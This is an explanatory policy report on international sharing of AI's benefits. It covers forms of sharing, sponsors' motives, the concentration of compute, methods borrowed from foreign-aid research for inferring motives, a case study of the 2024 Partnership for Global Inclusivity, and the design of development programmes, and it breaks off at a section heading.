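# International sharing of AI's benefits: why different actors would do it, and how their motives shape programmes

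## What AI benefit sharing is and who could do it

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to support or speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of artificial intelligence. This definition follows *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A sponsor (a state, an international body, a foundation or a company) pays for or supplies something for a recipient abroad, which may be a country, an institution or a person.

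People who agree on little else have called for such sharing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put "broadly distributed benefits" first among the principles in its 2018 charter. The United Nations' AI Advisory Body argued for sharing in 2024 on grounds of development and self-determination, while Trump administration officials wanted American AI in emerging markets to counter rivals' influence there. A 2024 workshop paper, *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, sorted the practical proposals by whether they share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money. Dennis and colleagues kept that scheme and added an account of motives.

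### Sharing and ordinary trade

Most AI that crosses a border does so for commercial reasons. People in nearly 150 countries already use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Benefit sharing differs from this market diffusion in its intent. It is worth paying for because of its additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme. Netflix and Amazon's cloud business charge different prices in different countries to raise their profits. If a foundation paid for a similar discount on an AI service, and the discount reached clinics that would never otherwise have bought the service, that would be benefit sharing with an additional effect.

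Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, are hard to classify as either benefit sharing or AI spreading on its own. Dennis and colleagues list them as a way to share access, but also cite the hundreds of millions of downloads of Meta's Llama 2 as evidence that AI spreads without help. Both readings are fair, since the same release can serve a company's business and meet other people's needs.

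Sharing programmes are redundant if markets spread AI widely and quickly. The argument that markets won't do this used to rest largely on price. Dennis and colleagues estimated that in early 2025 a month's moderate use of a leading model through its paid interface cost about $18, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have since diverged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a list price of $50 per million tokens of output (tokens are word fragments, the unit of billing). *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reported a list price of $4.40 for the same amount from GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that beat Claude Fable 5 on one web-design test. The price argument has therefore weakened for many everyday uses.

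However, cheap tokens don't help people without an internet connection. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. The redundancy argument is therefore fairly strong for software aimed at people who already have a smartphone and internet access, but weak for networks, electricity and computing hardware.

### What a sponsor can share

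*Resource sharing* covers the inputs to AI development: technical skills, data, knowledge of training methods, and compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems). For example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab in Nairobi for East African organisations that build AI services, as part of a $1 billion digital package for Kenya. How easily a sponsor can withdraw such help depends on its form. It can cut off cloud computing at any time, but chips already installed on the recipient's premises are much harder to recover. It cannot take back the training it has given engineers, though the engineers may leave the country. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still working there in 2022.

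*Access sharing* gives others the use of finished systems, through applications, paid interfaces or downloadable models. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a sick cassava plant on a phone with no network connection, because the model runs on the device itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives this as an example of AI that its users own. No sponsor can switch that model off, whereas the company that runs a hosted service decides who may log in. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including Iran, Russia and Venezuela. Recipients can keep using a downloaded model if a foreign government changes its mind, but the developer cannot recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

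*Proceeds sharing* transfers part of the profits or tax revenue that AI produces. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, which could distribute the money. Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most, so they may value it more than goods or services that cost the same. A sponsor can't take back money it has already paid, but it can easily withdraw money it has only promised, unless the promise is legally binding. OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop its cap to attract investors by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote.

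### Three families of motive

Dennis and colleagues sort the reasons people give when calling for benefit sharing into three categories. These may not be the reasons they act on.

The *inclusive growth* motive is to raise living standards in low- and middle-income countries, which the World Bank defines as those with national income below about $14,000 per person (in 2023). Its supporters often appeal to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. They worry that AI's gains will go first to rich countries and owners of capital. Automation could also erode the advantage that many poorer countries have in labour-intensive work, which would leave them worse off than they are now, as well as further behind rich countries.

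*Technological self-determination* is a country's or people's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. The fear is that a country could become dependent on excellent AI services from abroad, and grow richer from them, but have no say in how they work or whether they continue. Indigenous peoples make a similar claim within states, as Māori groups in New Zealand do over data about their people and lands.

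The *geopolitical* family treats sharing as a lever, and contains four aims:

- Safety standards. A sponsor can make benefits depend on joining international rules for AI. The model is "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.
- Less racing. A country that expects a share of the gains loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. The effect can also run backwards: in some models of competition, sharing the technology itself narrows the gap and draws a laggard into a race it would have sat out.
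- Collective security. Defensive tools, such as software that finds security flaws or detects outbreaks of disease, also protect the country that gives them away. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit.
- Partnerships. A state can use AI to win diplomatic support, customers for its companies, or help in keeping chips from a rival.

Some of the motives the report classes as geopolitical could also be altruistic, so its contrast between them and the altruistic motives of growth and self-determination is too neat. Fewer arms-race pressures and fewer pandemics would benefit nearly everyone, whereas a partnership that excludes a competitor comes at someone's expense. A safety campaigner with no loyalty to any government would also be classed as having a geopolitical motive. Programme designers need to treat the four aims separately, because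 a sponsor seeking safety standards has reason to include its rivals, while a sponsor seeking allies has reason to exclude them.

The motive for sharing AI's benefits and the form that sharing takes constrain each other. In a summary of the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis link resource sharing to self-determination because it lets countries build their own systems, but they warn that it spreads technology with military uses. Access sharing may be easier to arrange. Cash leaves recipients the most freedom but may do little for a country that wants to take part in developing AI.

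### Who has something to share at the end of 2026

A frontier AI state is a country that hosts companies developing the most advanced general-purpose AI. The United States and China are well ahead of all other countries, and the United States has far more computing power than China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), who wrote about the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

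American allies have little computing power to spare. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less than a single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Latecomers can't easily make their own chips either. Almost all the computing power behind notable models comes through one foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

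Governments own little of this hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The US government's power over other countries' supply comes mainly from export controls, which determine who may buy. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where the work takes place. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one; Vietnamese companies occupy one, while Vietnam hosts four. Neither connection by itself gives a government control, so a minister who promises compute to a foreign partner may be promising something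 that a private company owns.

Chinese developers, however, lead in open-weight models. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers hold most of the top places among popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them, and other developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen alone, 凤凰网科技 reported. Since January 2026, the best open-weight systems have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. So American firms control most of the compute, Chinese firms give away many of the most popular models, and most other would-be sponsors must either buy the resources they want to share or give money.

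### One gift in three hands

Suppose a sponsor has 10,000 AI chips to share, each equivalent to an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so the gift would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But it would be only about 0.05% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at the equivalent of 20 million H100s.

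A development agency would ask how much good each dollar does. If it applied that test consistently, it would also consider selling the chips and sending the cash instead. If it kept them, it would probably leave them in an existing data centre and give cloud time to health services, farm advisers and local software firms in poor countries, mostly to run models that already exist. The chips' location would matter little to it. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper covering 85 countries, finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20% between countries, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price.

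The recipient government would want to own the chips, install them at home and have its own engineers decide what runs on them. It might train models in national languages and accept that fewer people benefit in the first years. It would resist a clause tying it to one foreign cloud company. But chips are of limited use without skilled staff and reliable power. Lokshin's results also suggest that covering costs by renting spare capacity to foreigners would be hard, because buyers care about enforceable data rules, stable regulation and political alignment, and small frictions in these areas wipe out the advantage of cheap electricity.

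A foreign ministry would choose recipients from the countries whose support it needs, which might not include the poorest. It would prefer to offer yearly, renewable loans of computing capacity in data centres run by a company from its own country, in return for help with export controls or votes on AI rules. The arrangement would be useful to the ministry partly because it could switch the chips off, but the recipient government would see that power as the dependence it set out to escape.

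### Five design choices

All three would have to settle the same five matters, and their answers reveal more about a programme than its title does.

1. *What to share.* Resources, access and proceeds each come in several forms, and one often needs another to be of use. Data is worth little to a developer with no compute.
2. *With whom.* A sponsor has to choose between governments, institutions and individuals, and then find a rule for dividing the benefit. Equal shares for every state, shares by population and priority for the poorest give very different results, and no agreed answer exists.
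3. *On what conditions.* A condition is something a recipient must do, or refrain from doing, to receive or keep the benefit. Some conditions only ask for reports. Others reach further: under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for climate projects in developing countries, many technology transfers carried restrictive intellectual-property clauses that kept recipients from adapting what they got.
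4. *Under whose control.* Ownership, location and daily operation can lie in three different hands. A cloud provider that can check workloads for dangerous uses can usually also shut them down, so a safety measure and a means of pressure may be the same piece of machinery.
5. *For how long.* Hardware loses relative value fast. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace the 10,000 chips would make up about one thirty-fifth of their original share of world compute after three years, even if every one of them still worked. A sponsor that promised a fixed share of world capacity instead would have to more than triple its contribution every year.

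## How to tell why a sponsor is sharing

Almost every sponsor of an AI programme abroad says it wants to help the recipient, so announcements are a poor guide to motive. Researchers who study foreign aid have the same problem. In *Aid effectiveness and donor motives*, a survey of that research, Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg (2024) infer motives from where the money goes. They set aside official speeches and the labels donors put on their own projects, because donors overstate popular aims such as climate protection and because neither source would expose a motive a donor wants to hide. An evaluator can treat an AI programme in much the same way, by looking for choices the sponsor would have made differently if it had wanted something else.

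### A procedure for inferring motive

The first thing to check is the sponsor's stated purpose, in the most practical document available. A grant notice or contract is more useful than a launch speech because it sets out who may apply and what counts as success. It helps to work out what a sponsor with that purpose would choose before looking at what this one chose, since it is easy to find a kind reason for any choice afterwards. Familiar terms can also mislead. Chavez (2026) points out in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that the Trump administration now offers partners "sovereign AI" built from American technology, while many of those partners want to depend less on the United States.

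The next step is to compare the recipients with those each motive would favour. A grant to a poor ally fits both development and diplomacy, so it doesn't help distinguish them. A choice between a poor country with nothing to offer the sponsor and a richer country with a useful vote is more informative. If, for example, a development agency would pick the poor country nine times in ten and a foreign ministry would pick it three times in ten, seeing the sponsor pick the poor country should triple the odds that its main motive is development. A second such choice would triple the odds again only if it were independent of the first, and choices within one programme rarely are.

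The form of the benefit can also help show why a sponsor is sharing. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) contrasts two American deals in Africa. In December 2024, the US government's development finance corporation invested $90 million in Cassava Technologies, an African company that builds digital infrastructure. In November 2025, the State Department offered up to $150 million to expand medical deliveries by Zipline, a Californian company, provided that African governments signed $400 million in contracts. The Cassava deal left ownership in Africa, which suits self-determination, although Cassava uses technology from the American company Nvidia. The Zipline deal may get medicines to patients sooner, and it finds customers for an American firm.

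A sponsor's conditions can indicate its motives if we look at who gains when the recipient complies. Requiring clinics to report how they use an AI service helps the sponsor run the programme. A ban on a rival's equipment serves the sponsor's foreign policy, and a safety test may protect everyone. Some conditions can reasonably be explained by two motives. For example, Zipline's contracts secure sales, but they also test whether governments value the deliveries enough to pay for them.

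The power to withdraw is harder to interpret, because it can serve either safety or pressure. A sponsor that wants development has a reason to give it up, since a hospital can't plan around credits that the sponsor might cancel next year. If the sponsor keeps the power, the conditions for using it are better evidence of motive than the power itself. A contract that allows suspension only after a specified kind of misuse fits a safety motive, whereas one that allows it at the sponsor's discretion fits a wish for leverage.

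Finally, an assessor can estimate what the market would have done anyway by comparing the pledge with the company's earlier investment plans, its usual discounts and its competitors' free offers. If the company would have built a data centre without the programme, the announcement reflects its marketing more than its generosity. Choices that lose the sponsor money, customers or allies deserve the most weight throughout the assessment, because a sponsor can make choices without such losses just for appearance's sake.

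### What different actors want, and how to check

A programme backed by two institutions can have two stated purposes. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the US Treasury announced a new World Bank fund to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This is a common development aim, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, listed the fund among several meant to help developing countries pay for AI "as they import the American AI stack", as MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* reported. The development reading is more plausible if borrowers may spend the money on Chinese or Indian systems. If they may not, the fund is closer to the American AI Exports Program, which offers consortia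 of companies financing and preferential export licences, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

| Actor | Motives it states | Choices that would confirm them | Choices that would contradict them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | Sustainable Development Goals; self-determination | Money follows need; poorer members help to set the rules | Money follows members' votes or the wishes of the largest funders |
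| Development banks | Growth; removing barriers to adoption | Borrowers choose any supplier; loans reach places that private investors avoid | Loans tied to one country's technology; lending that rises when a borrower's vote matters |
| Recipient governments | Control over their own technology; local skills and research, as Okolo reports | Local ownership, several suppliers, access for universities and small firms | An exclusive deal with one foreign company; systems used mainly to watch citizens |
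| Frontier AI states: United States | Exports; less Chinese influence | Aid tied to American products; priority for contested countries | Free choice of supplier for countries of no strategic value |
| Frontier AI states: China | Closing the gap in AI between countries; respect for sovereignty | No political demands; freedom to buy elsewhere | Help that depends on diplomatic support or on Chinese equipment |
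| Companies | Benefits for everyone | Paying for users who will never be customers; help that works with competitors' products | Credits for their own products only; old investments under a new name |
| Safety advocates | Common safety rules; less racing, in the account of Dennis and colleagues | Rivals may join; access depends on testing | Excluding rivals that accept the rules; sharing dangerous systems without checks |

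A choice that contradicts a stated motive doesn't prove bad faith. A UN agency may fund a middle-income country because that country has the staff to run a pilot, and a safety group may accept an allies-only agreement because it can't get a wider one. These motives also aren't the only reasons for sharing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), for example, hold in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that sharing is a duty.

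### What decades of foreign aid reveal about donors

Economists have applied the same kind of test to foreign aid, using far more data than AI programmes will provide for years. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, Alesina and Dollar (2000) compared the aid that countries received with their income, policies, colonial history and voting in the UN General Assembly. They concluded that political and strategic considerations influenced aid as much as recipients' needs and policies. Countries that became more democratic also got more aid, so donors were not rewarding only loyalty.

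Their main regression covered 397 observations of recipient countries and accounted for 63% of the variation in total bilateral aid, which governments give directly to other governments. All else equal, a country that had been a colony for twice as long got about 22% more aid. Egypt received nearly five times as much as its other characteristics predicted. The coefficients also imply that aid peaked at an income of about $800 per person, so the poorest countries did not get the most.

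The result on UN votes has held up less well than the result on colonies. In the original regression, countries that voted with Japan received more aid, while voting with the United States made no difference to the total from all donors. Häge and Hug (2015), in *Consensus voting and similarity measures in international organisations*, repeated the analysis with measures that account for chance agreement between countries and for the many resolutions the General Assembly adopts without a vote. In their main replication of total aid, the effect of a longer colonial past remained but was about half its original size. The voting effects were "far from robust". For American aid alone, voting with the United States predicted more aid under only one of four alternative measures.

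A correlation between votes and aid wouldn't show which caused which. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used a better test. Ten of the Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and can't immediately stand again, so a country's vote becomes more valuable and then less valuable on a known schedule. Kuziemko and Werker tracked American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, a total of 5,425 country-years. They compared each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide and regional trends, and found that American aid rose by 59% while a country sat on the council. The estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, the true increase could be anywhere from almost zero to about 150%.

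The variation between years is more persuasive than the average. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into quiet, middling and important ones by the number of *New York Times* articles about the council. Members got essentially no extra aid in quiet years and almost 170% more in important ones. Controlling for income per person reduced the increase in important years to about 110%, but also shrank the sample by a quarter. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and cannot know whether a war will break out during their term, so this difference is hard to explain by the kind of country that wins a seat.

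The timing fits too. Aid was at its usual level in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of service and then fell back. It should have stayed higher afterwards if the seat had merely drawn attention to the country's poverty, and begun to rise earlier if the country had been growing more influential. The average gain was about $16 million from the United States and $1 million from the UN, according to an article reproduced by Global Policy Forum.

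Giving through an international body reduced the effect but did not remove it. UN aid rose by 8% on average, too little to distinguish from chance, but by 53% in important years. Most of the increase came from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which Kuziemko and Werker say the United States has long had great influence. For a UN-run AI fund, who controls the agency is therefore at least as informative as its UN affiliation.

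In most of the credible studies covered by Dreher and colleagues' survey, aid has had a small positive effect on economic growth or no robust effect. Aid has done better at some of donors' other goals. It helps them win political concessions, and aid for trade seems to raise trade. Results on conflict and migration are mixed. Aid given in return for concessions can fail to promote development, partly because donors adjust which sectors and channels they fund to suit that motive. A growth target is therefore the right test for a finance ministry deciding whether to accept an alliance-building programme as development aid, though it doesn't show whether the programme worked for its sponsor.

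Most studies in the survey find that poorer countries get more aid, but the effect is small. A 1% fall in income per person goes with between 0.035% and 0.55% more aid. Between 1960 and 2013, the poorest fifth of countries never received more than 5.25% of aid in a year. Figures like these are better evidence of a donor's motives than its reputation is. In data on 110 countries from 2002 to 2016, Chinese development finance responded more to human development needs than aid from the United States, the World Bank or the main group of rich donor countries did.

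### How far this carries over to AI

The aid studies give good reason to expect strategic interests to affect who gets AI, especially in years when a recipient's vote or territory suddenly matters. They don't show the motive behind any particular AI programme. Even in aid, the same allocation can fit opposite motives. Donors may favour poor countries out of concern for them or because, as Dreher and colleagues note, their political support costs less. The motive for free cybersecurity training is similarly hard to identify, because the training helps the recipient's hospitals, protects the sponsor's own networks and introduces officials to the sponsor's companies.

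People within the same government may also have different motives. Trade officials may want sales while aid staff want results in clinics, and the people who run projects have their own concerns. Briggs, whose work Dreher and colleagues discuss, examined 1,400 World Bank and African Development Bank projects in 17 African countries and found that richer regions received more of the money. World Bank project leaders told Briggs in a survey that they thought aid worked better in poor and remote areas, but they avoided those areas because projects there were harder to carry out. This practical difficulty, rather than politics, may also explain why an AI programme ends up in capital cities with good internet.

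The shortage of cases is the biggest obstacle. Kuziemko and Werker needed more than five decades of data to estimate an average effect that was barely statistically significant. Most AI sharing programmes have existed for only a year or two, and many have not yet delivered anything, so a regression on them would mostly measure noise. The aid studies also concern governments spending public money, whereas much of the AI comes from companies, and the evidence of their motives is in contracts and price lists. For now, an evaluator has to examine programmes one at a time, and should expect to rule out some motives more often than to establish a single one.

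### The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI

The American government launched one of the best-documented examples in New York on 23 September 2024. The State Department's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024) describes a joint commitment of more than $100 million to use AI for sustainable development and a better quality of life in developing countries. The partners would work on compute (including credits and access to models), training, and local datasets. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, also said that day that making AI more inclusive was "not an act of generosity" and served the interests of the United States and its firms.

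| Sponsor | Pledge | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | $10 million in aid, "subject to the availability of funds" | Developing countries, partly through compute credits |
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits | People and organisations with poor access to AI |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to its Claude models | Government projects on public services, democracy and the SDGs |
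| Google | $120 million for AI education and training | Learners worldwide, through non-profit groups |
| IBM | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028 | Vulnerable populations facing environmental problems |
| Meta | More than $10 million in 2024 and 2025 | Developers, small firms and governments, largely for work with its Llama models |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion in 2024 and 2025 for data centres, connectivity and skills | Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America |
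| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training | Developers and IT staff in emerging economies |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in credits, with training | Developers and organisations in low- and middle-income countries |

These amounts don't add up to the headline figure. Google's training money alone exceeds $100 million, and Microsoft's investment is 120 times that amount. Several companies probably listed work they had already planned. IBM was extending an existing scheme, and Google set aside only $10 million for the partnership's aims. Microsoft's data centres would also serve paying customers, but even commercial projects did not always proceed as planned. Okolo cites reporting that construction of a planned $1 billion Microsoft data centre in Kenya had not begun, although the company meant to open it in May 2026.

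The choice of recipients only loosely fits a development motive. OpenAI limited its offer to low- and middle-income countries, but the partnership announced no ranking by need and no list of priority countries. In January 2025 the State Department invited expressions of interest. Turkey's higher-education council, YÖK (2025), passed the invitation on, so it reached a NATO ally with a much higher income than the poorest countries. In the blog post *Apply Now*, Vota (2025) inferred from the terms that the first round probably concerned Anthropic's credits and that each project needed a leader with a government affiliation. Such a rule could help public services adopt AI, and it would also put the State Department in touch with officials it might want to know.

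The benefits were mostly training and credits, often for the giver's own products. These can help a clinic or a start-up quickly, and companies often use them to win customers, but they do little for recipients' self-determination. Llama can run on a recipient's own machines, and Nvidia mentioned hardware grants to universities, but most of the credits were for time on computers that the sponsors controlled. Few conditions were visible beyond a commitment to safe and trustworthy AI, and none required recipients to reject Chinese technology. Market-building is therefore a strong explanation for the companies' involvement. Development and diplomacy both remain plausible motives for the State Department, and its choice of grantees would have been the best way to tell which applied.

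It probably never got that far. Applications were due on 31 January 2025, but on 24 January the new administration ordered an immediate halt to new foreign-aid spending (Igoe 2025, *State Department issues stop-work order on US aid*). The partnership's $10 million was foreign aid, so the order covered it. Work at the department's cyber and digital bureau essentially stopped, according to The Record's *Cyber diplomacy funding halted as US issues broad freeze on foreign aid*. According to Kenny, USAID, the American aid agency that was to run some of the related projects, effectively closed on 1 July 2025. By January 2026, Okolo was describing the partnership's status as "unclear" in one passage and calling it "inoperational" in another. Not all of the companies' pledges depended on federal money, and some of the work may have continued under the companies' own names.

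The same bureau returned to AI aid in March 2026 with a $4 million programme, described in the State Department's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It offers much the same help as the partnership, including training and cloud credits, and uses aid money Congress appropriated for 2024. Its motive is much easier to identify. The programme aims to prepare partner countries to "ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies" and to limit the spread of Chinese models. Only organisations based in the United States could apply, whereas the bureau had opened an earlier competition, described in the State Department's *Responsible Approaches to AI* (2024), to foreign non-profits and international bodies. The winner must report how many people it trains, how many deals it supports, how many of those deals involve an American company, and the dollar value of completed deals.

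## Designing for development and the Sustainable Development Goals

A sponsor with a development motive wants people in low- and middle-income countries to live better than they would without its help. The Sustainable Development Goals list what "better" could mean, and the world is behind on most of them. The UN has trend data for 139 of the targets under the 17 goals. Of these, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level, according to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). Moderate progress often won't be enough to meet the 2030 deadline. The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network projects that countries will achieve only 16% of the targets in time, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

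Some gains since 2015 matter directly for AI. The share of people who use the internet rose from 40% to 74%, and 92% of people now have electricity. But one person in ten still lives in extreme poverty, 2.1 billion lack safely managed drinking water, and maternal mortality is nearly three times the target. Official aid fell by a record 23% in 2025, and the United Nations estimates that funding for the goals falls short by $4 trillion a year.

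No AI programme could fill a gap of that size. The narrower case for AI is that it can cheaply supply some of the expertise poor countries lack. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. AI can do much less about a lack of physical infrastructure, such as water pipes.

### How AI could widen or narrow the gap between countries

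AI could take away some of the advantage that poorer countries get from cheap labour. A company moves its call centre abroad because wages are lower there. If software can answer the calls for less than those wages, the company has no reason to move, and the poorer country loses both the export earnings and the skills its workers would have gained. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that countries relying on such outsourcing already face growing pressure, although AI is not yet replacing large numbers of jobs in most developing countries.

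The gains may also go to owners of capital, who mostly live elsewhere. When a firm in Lagos replaces a clerk with a foreign AI service, part of the clerk's former wage goes to a company abroad, and the government loses income tax. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, describes an extreme scenario in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. In that scenario, labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. This is one model's result under full automation, and the panel also cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years.

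Workers in poorer countries are less exposed to automation for now. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). It could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. Developing countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could help for each job at risk, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. These are estimates of potential, however, and the Bank expects much smaller productivity gains in developing countries than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay at current levels.

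A poor country can gain from AI and still fall further behind. Suppose that income per person in a rich country is 20 times that in a poor one, and that AI raises it by 10% in the rich country and 4% in the poor one. The ratio would then grow to about 21 to 1. A sponsor that wants to reduce poverty would welcome this outcome, but one that wants to reduce inequality between countries might not. The SDGs include both aims, so a programme should state which one it serves.

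The hopeful case for AI in development depends on how quickly poor countries can use what others have built. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took about 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The World Bank notes that adopting and adapting AI costs far less than building it from scratch. However, the ChatGPT figure doesn't show how quickly low-income countries are adopting AI. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so.

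### Choosing an outcome and finding what blocks it

A development programme should begin with a measurable outcome, such as children's reading scores, deaths in childbirth or farm incomes. Counts of people trained or accounts opened measure only the sponsor's activity. The UN now has data on nearly every SDG indicator, but ten years ago it lacked data on half of them, so a sponsor can often pick an outcome that the government already tracks. National figures change for too many reasons to show whether a single programme worked, so the sponsor also needs to measure the outcome among the people it serves. Such measurement is rare in AI. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

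The sponsor can then ask what stops people from reaching the outcome today. An online maths tutor needs electricity, an internet connection, a device, a language the pupil understands and a teacher who knows how to use the tutor. If any one is missing, the others are of little use. The table combines figures from the World Bank and the UN panel with some remedies a sponsor might consider.

| Obstacle | Evidence | Possible remedies |
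|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack a reliable supply | Grid connections; solar panels and batteries |
| Internet | More than two-thirds of those schools lack dependable access | Connections; models that run offline |
| Devices | Many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone | Voice services for basic phones; shared computers |
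| Language | People speak more than 7,000 languages, of which just over 1,000 have the foundations for use in AI | Recordings, texts and tests in local languages |
| Skills | Nearly nine in ten ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text | Basic teaching; training for staff; spoken interfaces |

A purely online tutor could therefore work dependably in fewer than a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa, however good the model is.

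Even when people can use an AI tool, it may not suit local conditions. One tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries, where doctors order more of them. A tool's benefits also depend on local services. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits the results partly to an existing care network that treated the patients identified by screening.

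### Cash, infrastructure or an AI application

Cash is a useful benchmark for a development programme because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. An AI project that does less good per dollar than cash is hard to justify on development grounds. But a single household can't buy a power line or pay a company to build a speech model in its language. A sponsor has a better case for providing these directly, since many people can share them.

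Infrastructure is often the better choice when the lack of it holds back more than AI. Electricity also lights schools and keeps clinics' vaccines cold, so the money isn't wasted if the AI project fails. A national data centre is much harder to justify, because it is expensive and clinics can rent computing time elsewhere.

An AI application makes most sense where expertise is lacking but nearly everything else is in place. It can then be very cheap to run. In a trial at clinics in Nairobi, described below, the language model cost about $0.04 per patient. That figure excludes the electronic records system, computers and staff training, which the clinics had built up over years. A sponsor starting from paper records would have to pay for those as well.

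### Choosing recipients by need

Choosing recipients by need is hard because the neediest places are often the least able to use AI. Suppose $1 million would bring a tutoring program to 50,000 pupils in towns whose schools have computers, or to 10,000 in villages where the sponsor must first pay for power. The villages are the better choice only if the benefit per pupil is five times as large there, after the sponsor gives any extra weight to poorer children's gains. The electricity's other uses would also count in the villages' favour. A sponsor may reasonably choose either, but if it never makes the comparison, it will probably choose the towns because projects are easier to run there.

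Finding poor households within a country is a separate problem. Researchers have tried to identify them from mobile-phone records, but the World Bank concludes from experience in Bangladesh that the method is not yet a solution. One risk is that the poorest people have no phone and so leave no records.

### Testing additionality

Counting a programme's users can greatly overstate its effect. Suppose a sponsor gives 100,000 pupils an AI tutor for three years. Without the programme, 60,000 of them would have found something equally good, and the other 40,000 would have waited three years for the market to provide it. Of the 300,000 pupil-years of tutoring the programme delivers, it therefore adds only 120,000. Its effect on learning is that 120,000 multiplied by what a pupil gains from a year with the tutor.

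The most reliable way to estimate these numbers is a randomised trial. If a sponsor can't reach every district at once, it can draw lots to decide which go first and compare them with those still waiting. The waiting districts must be free to use any AI on the market. Otherwise, the trial will show how AI affects pupils, but not what the programme adds.

### Field trials in education

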